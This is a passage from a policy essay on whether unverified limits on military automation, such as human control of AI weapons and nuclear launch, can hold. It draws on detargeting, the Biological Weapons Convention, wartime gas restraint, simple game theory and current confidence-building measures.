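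The evidence for China's no-first-use pledge may also be getting weaker. US intelligence says China has put missiles in about a third of the silos at its new bases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Chinese missile units carry out monthly readiness drills and rotate battalions to ready-to-launch status, and that some experts have begun to question the pledge. If China mounted warheads on its silo missiles so that it could fire them on warning of an attack, it could still keep the letter of its pledge, but outsiders would lose their best evidence for it. If China then fired on a false warning, it would have used nuclear weapons first without meaning to.

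### The 1994 agreement on where missiles point

In January 1994 US President Bill Clinton and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced that they would "detarget" their long-range missiles by May 30. The official text, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), says only that by then "those missiles will not be targeted". This is the closest precedent for an automation limit set in software, because each side promised to change only a setting, leaving its missiles, warheads and crews as they were.

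The computer that steers a long-range missile needs the target's coordinates before launch. Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told Congress that Russia had carried out the detargeting agreement by switching its missiles to a "zero flight plan", with no target selected. Each missile still held several wartime targets in its memory. The General Staff could re-aim every silo-based missile in about ten seconds by sending one order over a computer network called Signal-A.

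Three of the four US missile types held no target data, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The guidance system of the fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference, so the Air Force aimed it at the open ocean. American crews could restore the targets in seconds to minutes.

A detargeted American missile launched by mistake would fall in the ocean, but Blair said a Russian one would automatically switch back to its main wartime target. If Blair was right, the detargeting pledge reduced the danger of an accidental American launch but did almost nothing about a Russian one. Clinton administration officials nonetheless described detargeting as a significant protection against an accidental Russian launch.

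Nobody outside the Russian military could check any of this. In a July 1996 letter, Defense Secretary William Perry admitted that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting", as quoted in Weldon (1997), *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon*. Russia did not let outside observers confirm the change, according to The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort*, and its military leaders said openly that their forces were as ready as before. It is still unclear whether Russia detargeted every missile, or for how long. Blair's account came from his own research, and he acknowledged that nobody knew for sure.

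Even perfect monitoring would have added little. A Russian land-based missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and American satellites detect it soon after launch. If Russia restored its targets just before launching, a monitor that reported the change instantly would have given Washington about ten more seconds of warning. Monitoring would have helped more if Russia had restored its targets days ahead, but Russia had no reason to start early because the procedure took only ten seconds.

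The agreement's weak wording made the problem worse, because it covered the missiles' current setting and not the time needed to change it. Russia could keep the wartime targets in memory and still say truthfully that its missiles were not targeted. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) preferred physical steps such as taking warheads off missiles, which would take weeks to reverse and which satellites could see.

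At a ceremony in Paris in May 1997, Yeltsin announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he had meant only that Russia would stop aiming the missiles there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*. A year later the United States made a similar detargeting deal with China. At a briefing about a week after that deal was announced, a Pentagon spokesman said that nobody had worked out the details, according to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News*. He added that American missiles had not been aimed at any country since 1994, so the United States had nothing to change.

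### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 resembles a capability limit in that it bans a whole class of weapon, but its ban on microbes and other agents depends on what they are for. Laboratories need dangerous microbes to make vaccines, and the tanks that grow them can also supply a weapon, so the treaty bans agents only of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". In many cases an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory was for, much as an inspector of armed drones would have to find out how a crew meant to use them.

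Britain's original draft would also have banned research and included on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to CISSM, a center for security studies at the University of Maryland. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program. The Soviet Union was violating the treaty from the day it took effect in March 1975.

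The Soviet biological weapons program had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, according to testimony by the scholar Milton Leitenberg in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). They belonged to the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. The military also ran a large open-air test site.

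Outsiders got a clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreigners could not inspect the site. The Soviet Union had been breaking the treaty for more than 14 years before an insider exposed the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989, according to CISSM (2013). He described an effort ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated, FAS reports.

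In early 1992 Yeltsin acknowledged the program, and on April 11 he ordered an end to offensive research and the closure of the test sites. Historians quoted in the reference article *Soviet biological weapons program* say the military did not obey. That September Russia agreed to mutual visits with the United States and Britain, but the visits ended in the mid-1990s before the foreign visitors had got into Russia's military laboratories. Russia now says that it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work. Western officials still have doubts, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* points out that Russia, like any country with a large drug industry, has facilities and skills that could be used for civilian or weapons work.

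Yeltsin's admission encouraged other governments to try to add verification. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol under which states would declare certain facilities, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheater but would expose American companies' trade secrets and research on defenses against biological attack.

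The first objection had some force, because Biopreparat had a civilian cover and did some genuine civilian work. But the Soviet program would have been hard to hide from even a modest system of visits, because it needed dozens of sites, thousands of scientists and production lines far too big for vaccines. Inspectors would not have had to prove intent to ask why a vaccine plant could fill bombs. The protocol's supporters never had a chance to test this, and the convention still has no formal verification regime, according to the reference article *Biological Weapons Convention*. Iraq also violated the treaty under Saddam Hussein.

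### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On September 27, 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. These statements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were not a treaty and did not provide for inspections.

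Bush acted without waiting for a Soviet answer. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, the only proposals that depended on Soviet reciprocity were his call for talks and his plan for what became the START II treaty. Moscow and the closest American allies learned of his proposals only hours before the public did.

The United States took its bombers off alert, stored the weapons they carried, and stood down 450 land-based missiles and the missiles on ten submarines. Blair and colleagues write that these steps took only a few days. The Soviet Union deactivated more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. Over the following months both countries also moved many thousands of short-range warheads from their armies and navies to central depots. By comparison, they had needed nine years to negotiate START I, the treaty with inspections that they signed that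 July.

Outsiders could see that bombers stood without their weapons and that the armies had disbanded units equipped to fire nuclear shells and missiles. Inspectors under START I could later check some of the long-range missiles. But once a short-range warhead was in a bunker, nobody abroad could tell whether technicians had dismantled it.

Most of the doubts are about those bunkers. Blair told Congress in 1997 that Russia had 22,000 tactical nuclear weapons in many dozens of depots, and worried that it would send some back to its ships and borders because its conventional army had grown so weak. Later American estimates put the stock at no more than about 2,000, which suggests that Russia destroyed most of it. But in 2004 the State Department official Stephen Rademaker said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. Russia replied that the initiatives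 were goodwill gestures, not obligations. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had moved tactical warheads into Belarus, from which Moscow had withdrawn such weapons in the early 1990s.

### Comparing the pledges

| Pledge | Visible traces | Breakout time | Incentive to cheat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet no first use | Exercises and alerts, mostly secret | Minutes | High if war seemed certain | No proven breach; Russia dropped it in 1992–93 |
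| Chinese no first use | Warheads stored apart from missiles | Time to mount the warheads | Low while its arsenal can survive an attack | In force; evidence may be weakening |
| Detargeting | None | About ten seconds | Low, since the pledge cost almost nothing | Unknown |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Laboratories, which may have a peaceful use | None, as the Soviet program was already running | High if a state expects rivals to cheat | Massive Soviet violation |
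| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | Disbanded units and empty ships, but not the contents of bunkers | Probably days or weeks | Low at first, higher as Russia's army weakened | Mostly carried out; destruction uncertain |

Breakout time does not explain which pledges held. Russia could have broken the detargeting agreement in seconds, but had little reason to. The Soviet Union broke the biological treaty even though doing so took years and involved thousands of people, any of whom might have talked. It thought the weapons were worth having and did not expect to be caught.

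### What the record leaves out

These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often governments keep promises that nobody can check, because successful cheating leaves no record. Suppose governments make 20 such promises and secretly break eight, and outsiders discover three of the breaches. Historians would count 17 promises (85 percent) as kept, when governments had kept only 12 (60 percent).

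The known violations are also not typical of the hidden ones. The Soviet Union collapsed, its officers gave interviews, and its East German ally's files passed to a former enemy. Governments that survive can keep their secrets much longer. If Pasechnik had stayed in Leningrad and the Soviet state had lasted, the Biological Weapons Convention might pass for a treaty that worked without inspectors. No similar discovery could prove that a pledge was kept. If an archive contains no plan for a first strike, someone may have burned it, as the East German army did with many of its exercise papers.

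A pledge can also have political effects when other governments do not believe it. Brezhnev's promise put pressure on NATO to match it, which NATO could not easily do because it relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first to offset Soviet tanks. The Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet program, but it made the program illegal, so Yeltsin had to admit to a breach, not just to having a weapon, and order the program to end.

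These effects can also be harmful. Supporters of detargeting defended it as a symbol of better relations after the Cold War, but Clinton repeatedly told audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at America's children, a claim his own defense secretary had no means of checking. In a House debate recorded in the Congressional Record (1997), a critic counted 130 such statements. Voters who believed him had less reason to press for slower and more visible steps, such as removing warheads from missiles.

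## When a limit can hold without verification

Armies have mostly kept several limits that no inspector ever checked, though the Soviet Union broke another with its biological weapons program. Lin comes close to treating limits nobody can check as worthless, advising governments not to rely on agreements to forgo AI in their nuclear forces because such agreements cannot be verified.

### Bans that held without inspectors

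In 1899, delegates to a peace conference in The Hague agreed to ban bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body, which can cause much larger wounds than ordinary bullets. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, found that states had widely obeyed the ban for more than a century. They knew of alleged violations but no proven ones. States obeyed the ban even though some still had the bullets. Police in New York, France and Switzerland use them, according to *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, so their governments could probably supply them to soldiers easily.

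The ban has weakened somewhat. In *Old Laws, New Bullets*, Trobec (2026) sees an exception emerging this century for soldiers on police-like operations. An older ban, from 1868, covers explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams, yet small grenades and explosive cannon rounds are now common. Armies still generally avoid bullets meant to explode inside a person, as Scharre and Lamberth note, but they have stopped following the parts of the 1868 rule that would restrict them more.

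A 1995 protocol bans the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. According to FAS, it provides for no inspections or sanctions and does not forbid developing or stockpiling such lasers. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that the United States had prototypes of at least five laser weapons and had sent two of them to the Gulf War without using them. The protocol still lets armies dazzle enemies temporarily, which gives them much of the same advantage.

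The Second World War was a much harder test of an unverified limit. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but set up no inspections, and the United States had not ratified it. According to American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985), the United States produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, Germany 70,000, Britain 40,000 and Japan 7,500. Yet the major powers hardly used gas against one another's armies. Japan used it against China, which had no gas of its own, and Germany used it to murder people in the Holocaust.

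These bans did not need inspectors because outsiders would probably have noticed a breach. Doctors see unusual wounds and blinded soldiers, and a gas attack leaves many witnesses. A secret US Army report warned that an American decision to use gas would probably not stay secret for long, even with a faked Japanese gas attack as cover. The bans are weak precedents for a human-authorization rule because breaches of that rule leave few such signs.

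### Why armies held back

One explanation is that the forbidden weapons were not very useful. Admiral Ernest King, the American chief of naval operations, thought gas was less effective, pound for pound, than high explosive. When German flying bombs hit Britain in the summer of 1944, Churchill wanted to "drench the cities of the Ruhr" with gas, but British military advisers told him that this would divert aircraft from more effective bombing.

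But armed forces have judged gas useful on many occasions, as Price and Tannenwald point out in *Norms and Deterrence*. It forces soldiers into masks, which make it hard to breathe, see and aim. General George Marshall, the US Army chief of staff, believed that gas could have let American troops take Okinawa with few deaths.

Fear of retaliation explains some decisions better. After American forces suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days at the battle of Tarawa in 1943, the head of the Army's Chemical Warfare Service asked to use gas against Japan. Another general, Thomas Handy, objected that Germany might respond by gassing Allied troops due to land in France.

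That objection no longer applied after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Army planners thought Japan could retaliate only to a limited extent, mainly against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, and Marshall argued for using gas on soldiers who held out in caves. The National WWII Museum's *The Horribles* reports that President Truman turned Marshall down, citing Roosevelt's policy of using gas only in retaliation, but according to American Heritage, Marshall apparently never raised the matter with Truman. Either way, the United States did not use gas against Japan, even though Japan had little ability to retaliate with gas of its own.

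Price and Tannenwald take this as evidence of stigma. Fear of retaliation did not prevent the bombing of cities, and they explain the difference by arguing that governments had come to see gas as a separate and unacceptable kind of weapon. Legro stresses the customs of the military services. Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on the simplicity of the rule. "No gas" left nothing to interpret, and leaders could keep gas in depots under central control. Bombing was allowed against some targets but not others, and on August 24, 1940, German crews who had lost their way bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and restraint soon collapsed.

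Statistical work has not settled whether norms or deterrence better explains the non-use of gas. Kovačević, Afrimadona and Claar compared the two across the twentieth century and found that norms explained it better. A reply, *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, objects that inaccurate data and neglected alternatives may undermine the result.

The American decision not to use gas in 1945 is good evidence for stigma, but the test was incomplete. Earlier in the war, about three quarters of Americans opposed using gas first, but by mid-1945 nearly 40 percent supported using it. Marshall called gas useful rather than necessary, and the war ended before the planned invasion of Japan. American Heritage suggests that Truman might have given in if the fighting had dragged on.

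### Three games

Whether a promise needs checking depends on what a government would gain by breaking it. Suppose two rival states each choose between automating some decision and keeping a human in charge of it, which is called restraint here. The table gives one state's payoffs in three situations, with higher numbers for outcomes it likes better. The rival has the same payoffs with the roles reversed. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

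| Game | Both restrain | It restrains, rival automates | It automates, rival restrains | Both automate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restraint is always best | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Restraint is best if the rival restrains too | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Cheating always pays | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

In game 1, the state fears its own machine more than it values the machine's speed. If the rival restrains, restraint brings the state 4 and automation brings it 1. If the rival automates, restraint brings 2 and automation 0. Neither side needs to verify the other's restraint, because neither would want to cheat.

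In game 2, the right choice depends on *p*, the chance that the rival is restraining itself. Restraint brings 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, or 4*p* on average, while automation always brings 3. Restraint is therefore better only if

4*p* > 3, or *p* > 75%

Both states would prefer mutual restraint, but if each thinks the other only 70 percent likely to comply, both will automate. An unverified promise can help if it is believable enough to raise that estimate to 80 percent. (The next section covers how evidence can change such estimates.) The state can also lower the threshold without learning anything about its rival. If it made its forces safer, so that restraining alone brought 2 instead of 0, restraint would be the better choice whenever *p* exceeded 50 percent.

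A mistaken belief about the rival can alone end restraint in this game. Before Germany's first big gas attack in 1915, American newspapers wrongly reported that France had a poison gas shell. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the reports may have spurred Germany to develop its own gas.

Game 3 is the well-known prisoner's dilemma. Even a state certain that its rival is restraining itself gains 2 points by cheating, since automation brings 5 and restraint 3. A promise will hold only if the expected penalty is greater than that gain:

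chance of detection × penalty > 2

A penalty of 4 points works if the chance of detection is above 50 percent. But in the earlier example of an army that switched on a forbidden setting for one hour a month, ten years of monthly checks had only about a 15 percent chance of catching it. The penalty would then have to exceed 13 points, which is far more than anything at stake in the table.

The three explanations for past restraint affect these payoffs differently. A state has less to gain from cheating if the weapon has little military value. The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the victim would know what happened. Stigma can restrain even a secret breach, because some of the people needed to carry it out may object. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy cited Roosevelt's pledge in opposing Marshall's plan, and earlier in the war Roosevelt's known views had kept some planners from seriously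 considering gas. Low military value and stigma could support a human-authorization rule much more than retaliation could.

### Which game fits which decision

The decision to launch nuclear weapons looks most like game 1. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make that decision, and whatever the rival does, a leader has good reason to fear a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake. Lin therefore recommends self-restraint even without an agreement.

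Shorter decision times could change that. More governments might fear, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter, that an attack would kill their leaders before they could respond. In game 1, a state that restrains itself while its rival automates gets 2. Suppose that faster missiles leave its leaders too little time to respond before they lose their forces, so that this payoff falls to −1. If the rival automates, automation is now better, by 0 to −1. Restraint pays only if

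4*p* − (1 − *p*) > *p*, or *p* > 25%

The case is now a version of game 2 with a lower threshold. If leaders also came to believe that an automated first strike could win a war, the payoff for automating alone might rise from 1 to 5. They would then do better by cheating whatever the rival did, as in game 3.

Other uses of AI could cause the same shift. Lin warns that AI and better sensors might one day locate missile submarines, which now assure a country that it can retaliate. A state that lost this assurance would be under more pressure to launch its missiles on warning. Lin adds that a state could reduce the danger of launching on a false warning by giving up missiles that are vulnerable to a first strike, such as those in silos. The debate over AI in nuclear command therefore depends partly on which missiles a country has.

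Battlefield drones are closer to games 2 and 3. Gubrud and Altmann observe that states respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers without any compliance measures, but they want much stronger safeguards for autonomous weapons. Some autonomous weapons, especially swarms built to attack major weapon systems, could be very valuable in war. An army whose drones can keep fighting when jammed might defeat one whose drones must wait for a radio signal, which is the payoff of game 3. An army might accept restraint on drones that gain little from automation, such as those that watch a building for days before striking, if it expected the enemy to do the same.

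For commercial AI, much depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose a company could save $10 million a year by letting an AI agent act without human approval, at a 1 percent annual risk of an accident that costs $2 billion. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would keep requiring approval. If it expected to pay only a quarter, its expected loss would be $5 million and it would drop the requirement, especially if competitors were cutting their costs in the same way. Strict liability could therefore turn a case like game 3 into one like game 1. It would work less well for accidents large enough to bankrupt the company, which could not pay for all the damage.

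### What changes in a crisis

A sceptic can reply that these payoffs describe peacetime. In a crisis, leaders have less time, fear for their communications and trust their rivals less, and inspectors may have to leave. A state in game 2 that thought its rival 85 percent likely to comply might lower its estimate to 60 percent and automate, even if the rival had changed nothing. The rival might do the same. Churchill's view of gas also depended on circumstances. He said he would use it only if it was "life or death for us" or would shorten the war by a year. Britain had planned to use gas if Germany invaded.

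The reply is right about many limits, including the submarine rules, but the major powers refrained from using gas against each other through six years of total war. Germany did not use gas to stop the Normandy landings, although an American chemical-warfare expert later estimated that gas could have delayed them by six months. Leaders considered breaking the rule several times, and each time they decided against it because of the likely consequences, the small benefit or objections from their own side.

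That record gives more reason to hope that an unverified limit would hold for nuclear launch than for drones. Each day without a gas attack gave both sides evidence that the other was still holding back. If an enemy promised to keep humans in control of its drones, an army would get no such evidence, and any unusually fast strike might look like a breach. A leader who keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches for fear of a computer error doesn't depend on evidence about the enemy in the same way, but does need enough time to decide and weapons that would survive the wait.

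## Declarations, doctrine exchanges and confidence-building measures

A government that doubts a rival's restraint can at least ask for statements, briefings and messages, which specialists call confidence-building measures. These aim to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, without agreed limits or reductions, as Fujimoto and Benz explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The table compares four common types.

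| Measure | What it is | What it can reveal | What could expose a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A statement of what a state has, does or promises | The official position | For tanks, satellites and visits; for human control, very little |
| Doctrine exchange | Officers explain how their forces plan to fight, and answer questions | What they mean by their terms, and which steps they think need a person | Exercises that contradict the briefing, defectors, opened archives |
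| Notification | A message about one event, such as an exercise, a missile test or an accident | Time, place and purpose, so that nobody mistakes the event for an attack | Sensors that record something different |
| Rule of conduct | A rule on how forces behave near each other | Whether crews act with care | The crew of the other ship or aircraft |

The human-control pledges that nuclear powers have made are declarations of the kind that very little could expose.

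### Three precedents

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range. In May 1967, the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to stay well clear of the other navy's ships and use agreed signals. It also banned them from simulating attacks or shining searchlights at the other ship's bridge. Each navy had to give advance notice of dangerous activities on the high seas. After an incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés, and officers from both sides met every year to review complaints.

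In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain some of that drop. The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not prevent Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in 1988, in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. But each captain could see whether the other was obeying the rules, so neither navy had to rely on the other's word.

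The military doctrine seminars in Vienna dealt with plans, which are harder to observe. For three weeks in January and February 1990, senior officers from 35 countries explained their doctrines, force structures, training and budgets to one another and took questions. Colin Powell, the top American officer, and Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, attended. A second seminar followed in October 1991.

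A listener at the seminars could ask why an army with a defensive doctrine kept so many tanks near the border, and compare the answer with what satellites showed. The seminars' effect is hard to judge because the Warsaw Pact was falling apart at the time. Outsiders did not learn what the pact had rehearsed until Germany opened the East German files.

The Vienna Document combined several of these measures. It was first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, according to *Key documents* from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It is politically binding on all 57 OSCE members, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025).

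Every December, each member must send the others a list of its units, with their locations, troop numbers and major weapons. It must announce an exercise 42 days ahead if at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks will take part, and must also invite observers if the exercise reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. Each member must accept up to three short-notice inspections a year, as well as separate visits at which foreign officers compare a unit with its entry in the list.

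Governments found ways around the thresholds. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced a joint exercise with 12,700 troops, 300 below the level that required observers, but Western governments thought far more were taking part. The 42-day rule also exempts exercises held without advance notice to the troops involved, and Russia held many of these from 2013 on.

In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activities to ask Russia about the troops massing near its border. Russia did not explain them, stayed away from the meeting Ukraine then requested, and invaded less than two weeks later. The procedure did not stop the war, but Russia's failure to explain the troops was a warning that they might not be there for an exercise.

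Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of Russia's delegation at the Vienna talks, wrote on January 16, 2023, that Russia would not supply its annual data on its armed forces, according to European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists dates the public announcement to March 6. Gavrilov complained that the Czech Republic had suspended its commitments toward Russia, that Ukraine was refusing to take part in that year's exchange, and that Bulgaria, Poland and France had not invited Russian inspectors. He also expected any data Russia sent to other members to reach the Czechs and Ukrainians, Novaya Gazeta Europe reported in *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023). In wartime, an enemy can use a list of garrisons to choose targets.

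The problem extends beyond Europe. A board that advises the UN Secretary-General found that such measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone, but also weaken when governments abandon the agreements they are tied to (United Nations, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, 2026). The board notes that some arrangements, such as crisis hotlines and notices of missile launches, still reduce the risk of miscalculation.

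### What a declaration is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a statement should change an observer's mind. Let *p* be the observer's estimate, before the statement, that a state is complying. Let *a* be the share of compliant states that would make the statement, and *b* the share of violators that would. After hearing it, the observer should put the chance of compliance at

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

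Suppose the observer starts at 70 percent, and the state declares that humans control all its weapons. Nearly any government would say this, whether or not it was true. If 99 percent of compliant states and 95 percent of violators would make the declaration, the new estimate is

0.7 × 0.99 / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 71%

Now suppose that inspectors visit instead and find nothing wrong. If their method catches half of all violators and never accuses a compliant state, the estimate rises to

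0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 82%

In the second game of "When a limit can hold without verification", restraint was the better choice when the estimate was above 75 percent. The clean inspection raises the estimate past that threshold, but the declaration does not. An inspection isn't always better, though. If it catches only one violator in 20, a clean result raises the estimate only to about 71 percent, which is also below the threshold. Even that detection rate may be optimistic for a software setting that an army can change back before a visit.

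Repeating a declaration adds little evidence, because a government that has lied once will usually repeat the lie. If each declaration were independent evidence, ten of them would raise the estimate to 78 percent.

With the same figures, refusing to make the declaration would be much more informative than making it. Only 1 percent of compliant states would refuse, compared with 5 percent of violators, so the estimated probability of compliance would fall from 70 to about 32 percent. Real refusals are more ambiguous. When the United States dropped the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration, it did so to win over other countries, and it had already made the same promise elsewhere.

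### Costly signals

For a statement to raise the estimated probability that a state is complying from 70 to 75 percent, no more than 77 percent of violators could be willing to make it, assuming that 99 percent of compliant states would. Many violators must therefore expect to lose too much by making it. Scholars of bargaining call such a statement a costly signal.

To show which armies keep humans in charge, a declaration has to burden mainly violators. Suppose that a reputation for keeping humans in charge is worth 4 points to any army. An army loses nothing by claiming this in a press release, so every army does. An army could instead publish how many operators it has at each drone base and let foreign officers question them. An honest army might lose 1 point in secrecy. A cheating army might lose 6 points, because it would have to staff consoles it did not need and an operator might reveal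 the deception. The honest army would come out 3 points ahead and the cheating army 2 points behind, so only the honest army would make the offer.

A government could also publish its standing orders on who may approve an attack. If the published orders were false, thousands of its soldiers would know, and any of them could tell a journalist or a foreign spy. A law protecting soldiers who reported a disabled approval step would make lying even riskier.

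Honest armies may also be reluctant to publish operator numbers, since an enemy could use them to work out how many drones the army can steer at once. Suppose that only 40 percent of compliant states and 10 percent of violators would publish these figures. An observer who was initially 70 percent confident that a state was complying should become about 90 percent confident if it published them, but should drop only to about 61 percent if it didn't.

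### The measures now in place

The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to carry out legal reviews, train the people who use AI systems, test the systems for defined uses and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise to release appropriate information about these steps, but they decide how much. More than 50 countries had joined by late 2024, but not China or Russia. Members might disclose their national policies and perhaps some of their testing rules. A government with fully autonomous weapons could join without giving them up or lying about them, because the declaration does not require a person to approve each attack.

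The five recognized nuclear powers could disclose more in talks on nuclear doctrine, because each delegation can ask the others which steps need a person. The five have met regularly since 2009 and published a shared glossary of nuclear terms in 2015.

Interviews with two former US officials in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* show why such questions matter. Chris McGuire, who suggested in 2021 that the White House rule out AI for nuclear decisions, said a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons. But he expected leaders to delegate decisions once a nuclear war had begun, perhaps even leaving some on nuclear use to AI. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior White House official for arms control, imagined a president approving one overall option, after which autonomous weapons would strike their targets without further approval. He stressed that no American nuclear delivery system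 works this way now. But a Chinese reader of the 2022 American pledge to keep a human in the loop for all critical actions would be unlikely to guess that people who had worked on American policy thought this way.

A violator would lose almost nothing by sending well-briefed officials to such talks. The officials would be more likely to contradict themselves over several days of questions than in a one-page statement, but they could also decline to answer. Vaddi would not call the 2024 Biden-Xi statement an agreement, and described how each military is integrating AI as "a well-kept secret".

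The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they formally set up the dialogue and announced a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News.

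The caller chooses what to report through the channel, and the announcements do not define an incident. A state that had secretly automated its weapons could join without giving anything up, and might find the channel especially useful because it would have more accidents to explain. The channel could still prevent a war if a drone attacked by mistake and its owner explained this before the victim struck back. But the owner could also pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two capitals need to make a habit of talking before a crisis. That could help them judge such a call, since an official who has handled routine reports for years can compare it with those.

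The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons includes the ban on blinding lasers. In Geneva on November 21, 2026, its 128 parties gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. The convention works by consensus, and opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one.

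The experts' existing draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), treats a weapon as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the target parameters beforehand. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and encourages states to share voluntarily how they review new weapons, with allowance for national security and trade secrets. States would investigate incidents themselves, and the draft provides for no inspections or data exchange.

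The group adopted a final version by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia said that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Turkey said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the text does not require constant direct human control of a weapon.

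These statements are most of what the process has disclosed so far, and they are useful because other governments can learn from them how Russia and Turkey would interpret a promise of human control. A violator can take part without accepting any limits, since the decision imposes none during drafting, and could use the consensus rule to weaken the text.

### False reassurance

These measures are worth taking even if no one believes the declarations, because governments cannot check a rule until they agree on what it means. The draft's sentence on target parameters would settle one of the disputes over what counts as human authorization. Su and colleagues suggest that the nuclear-armed states could similarly work out which features of AI systems they find destabilizing.

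Notifications and rules of conduct can also prevent accidents, whether or not the parties are honest about automation. If uncrewed ships had to keep a fixed distance from crewed ones, both navies could see a breach without knowing who or what was steering, as they could under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.

Declarations can give later inspectors a starting point. Under New START, inspectors needed a database of declared missiles before they could look for undeclared ones. If an army declares in 2027 that two people must approve every shot from each of its 100 consoles, an inspector or a defector in 2030 can say whether that was true. If the army declares only that humans remain in control, they have much less to check.

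The main danger is that governments will treat a declaration as though someone had verified it. In the second game, mutual restraint is worth 4 points and automation is always worth 3. A leader who hears a declaration should put the chance of compliance at 71 percent, which makes restraint worth an average of 2.84 points, slightly less than automation. If the leader instead gives the declaration the weight of a clean inspection, restraint seems to be worth about 3.3 points. The leader then holds back and has a 29 percent chance of being unprepared for an automated rival. Voters can make the same mistake, and Clinton's claims about detargeted missiles encouraged them to.

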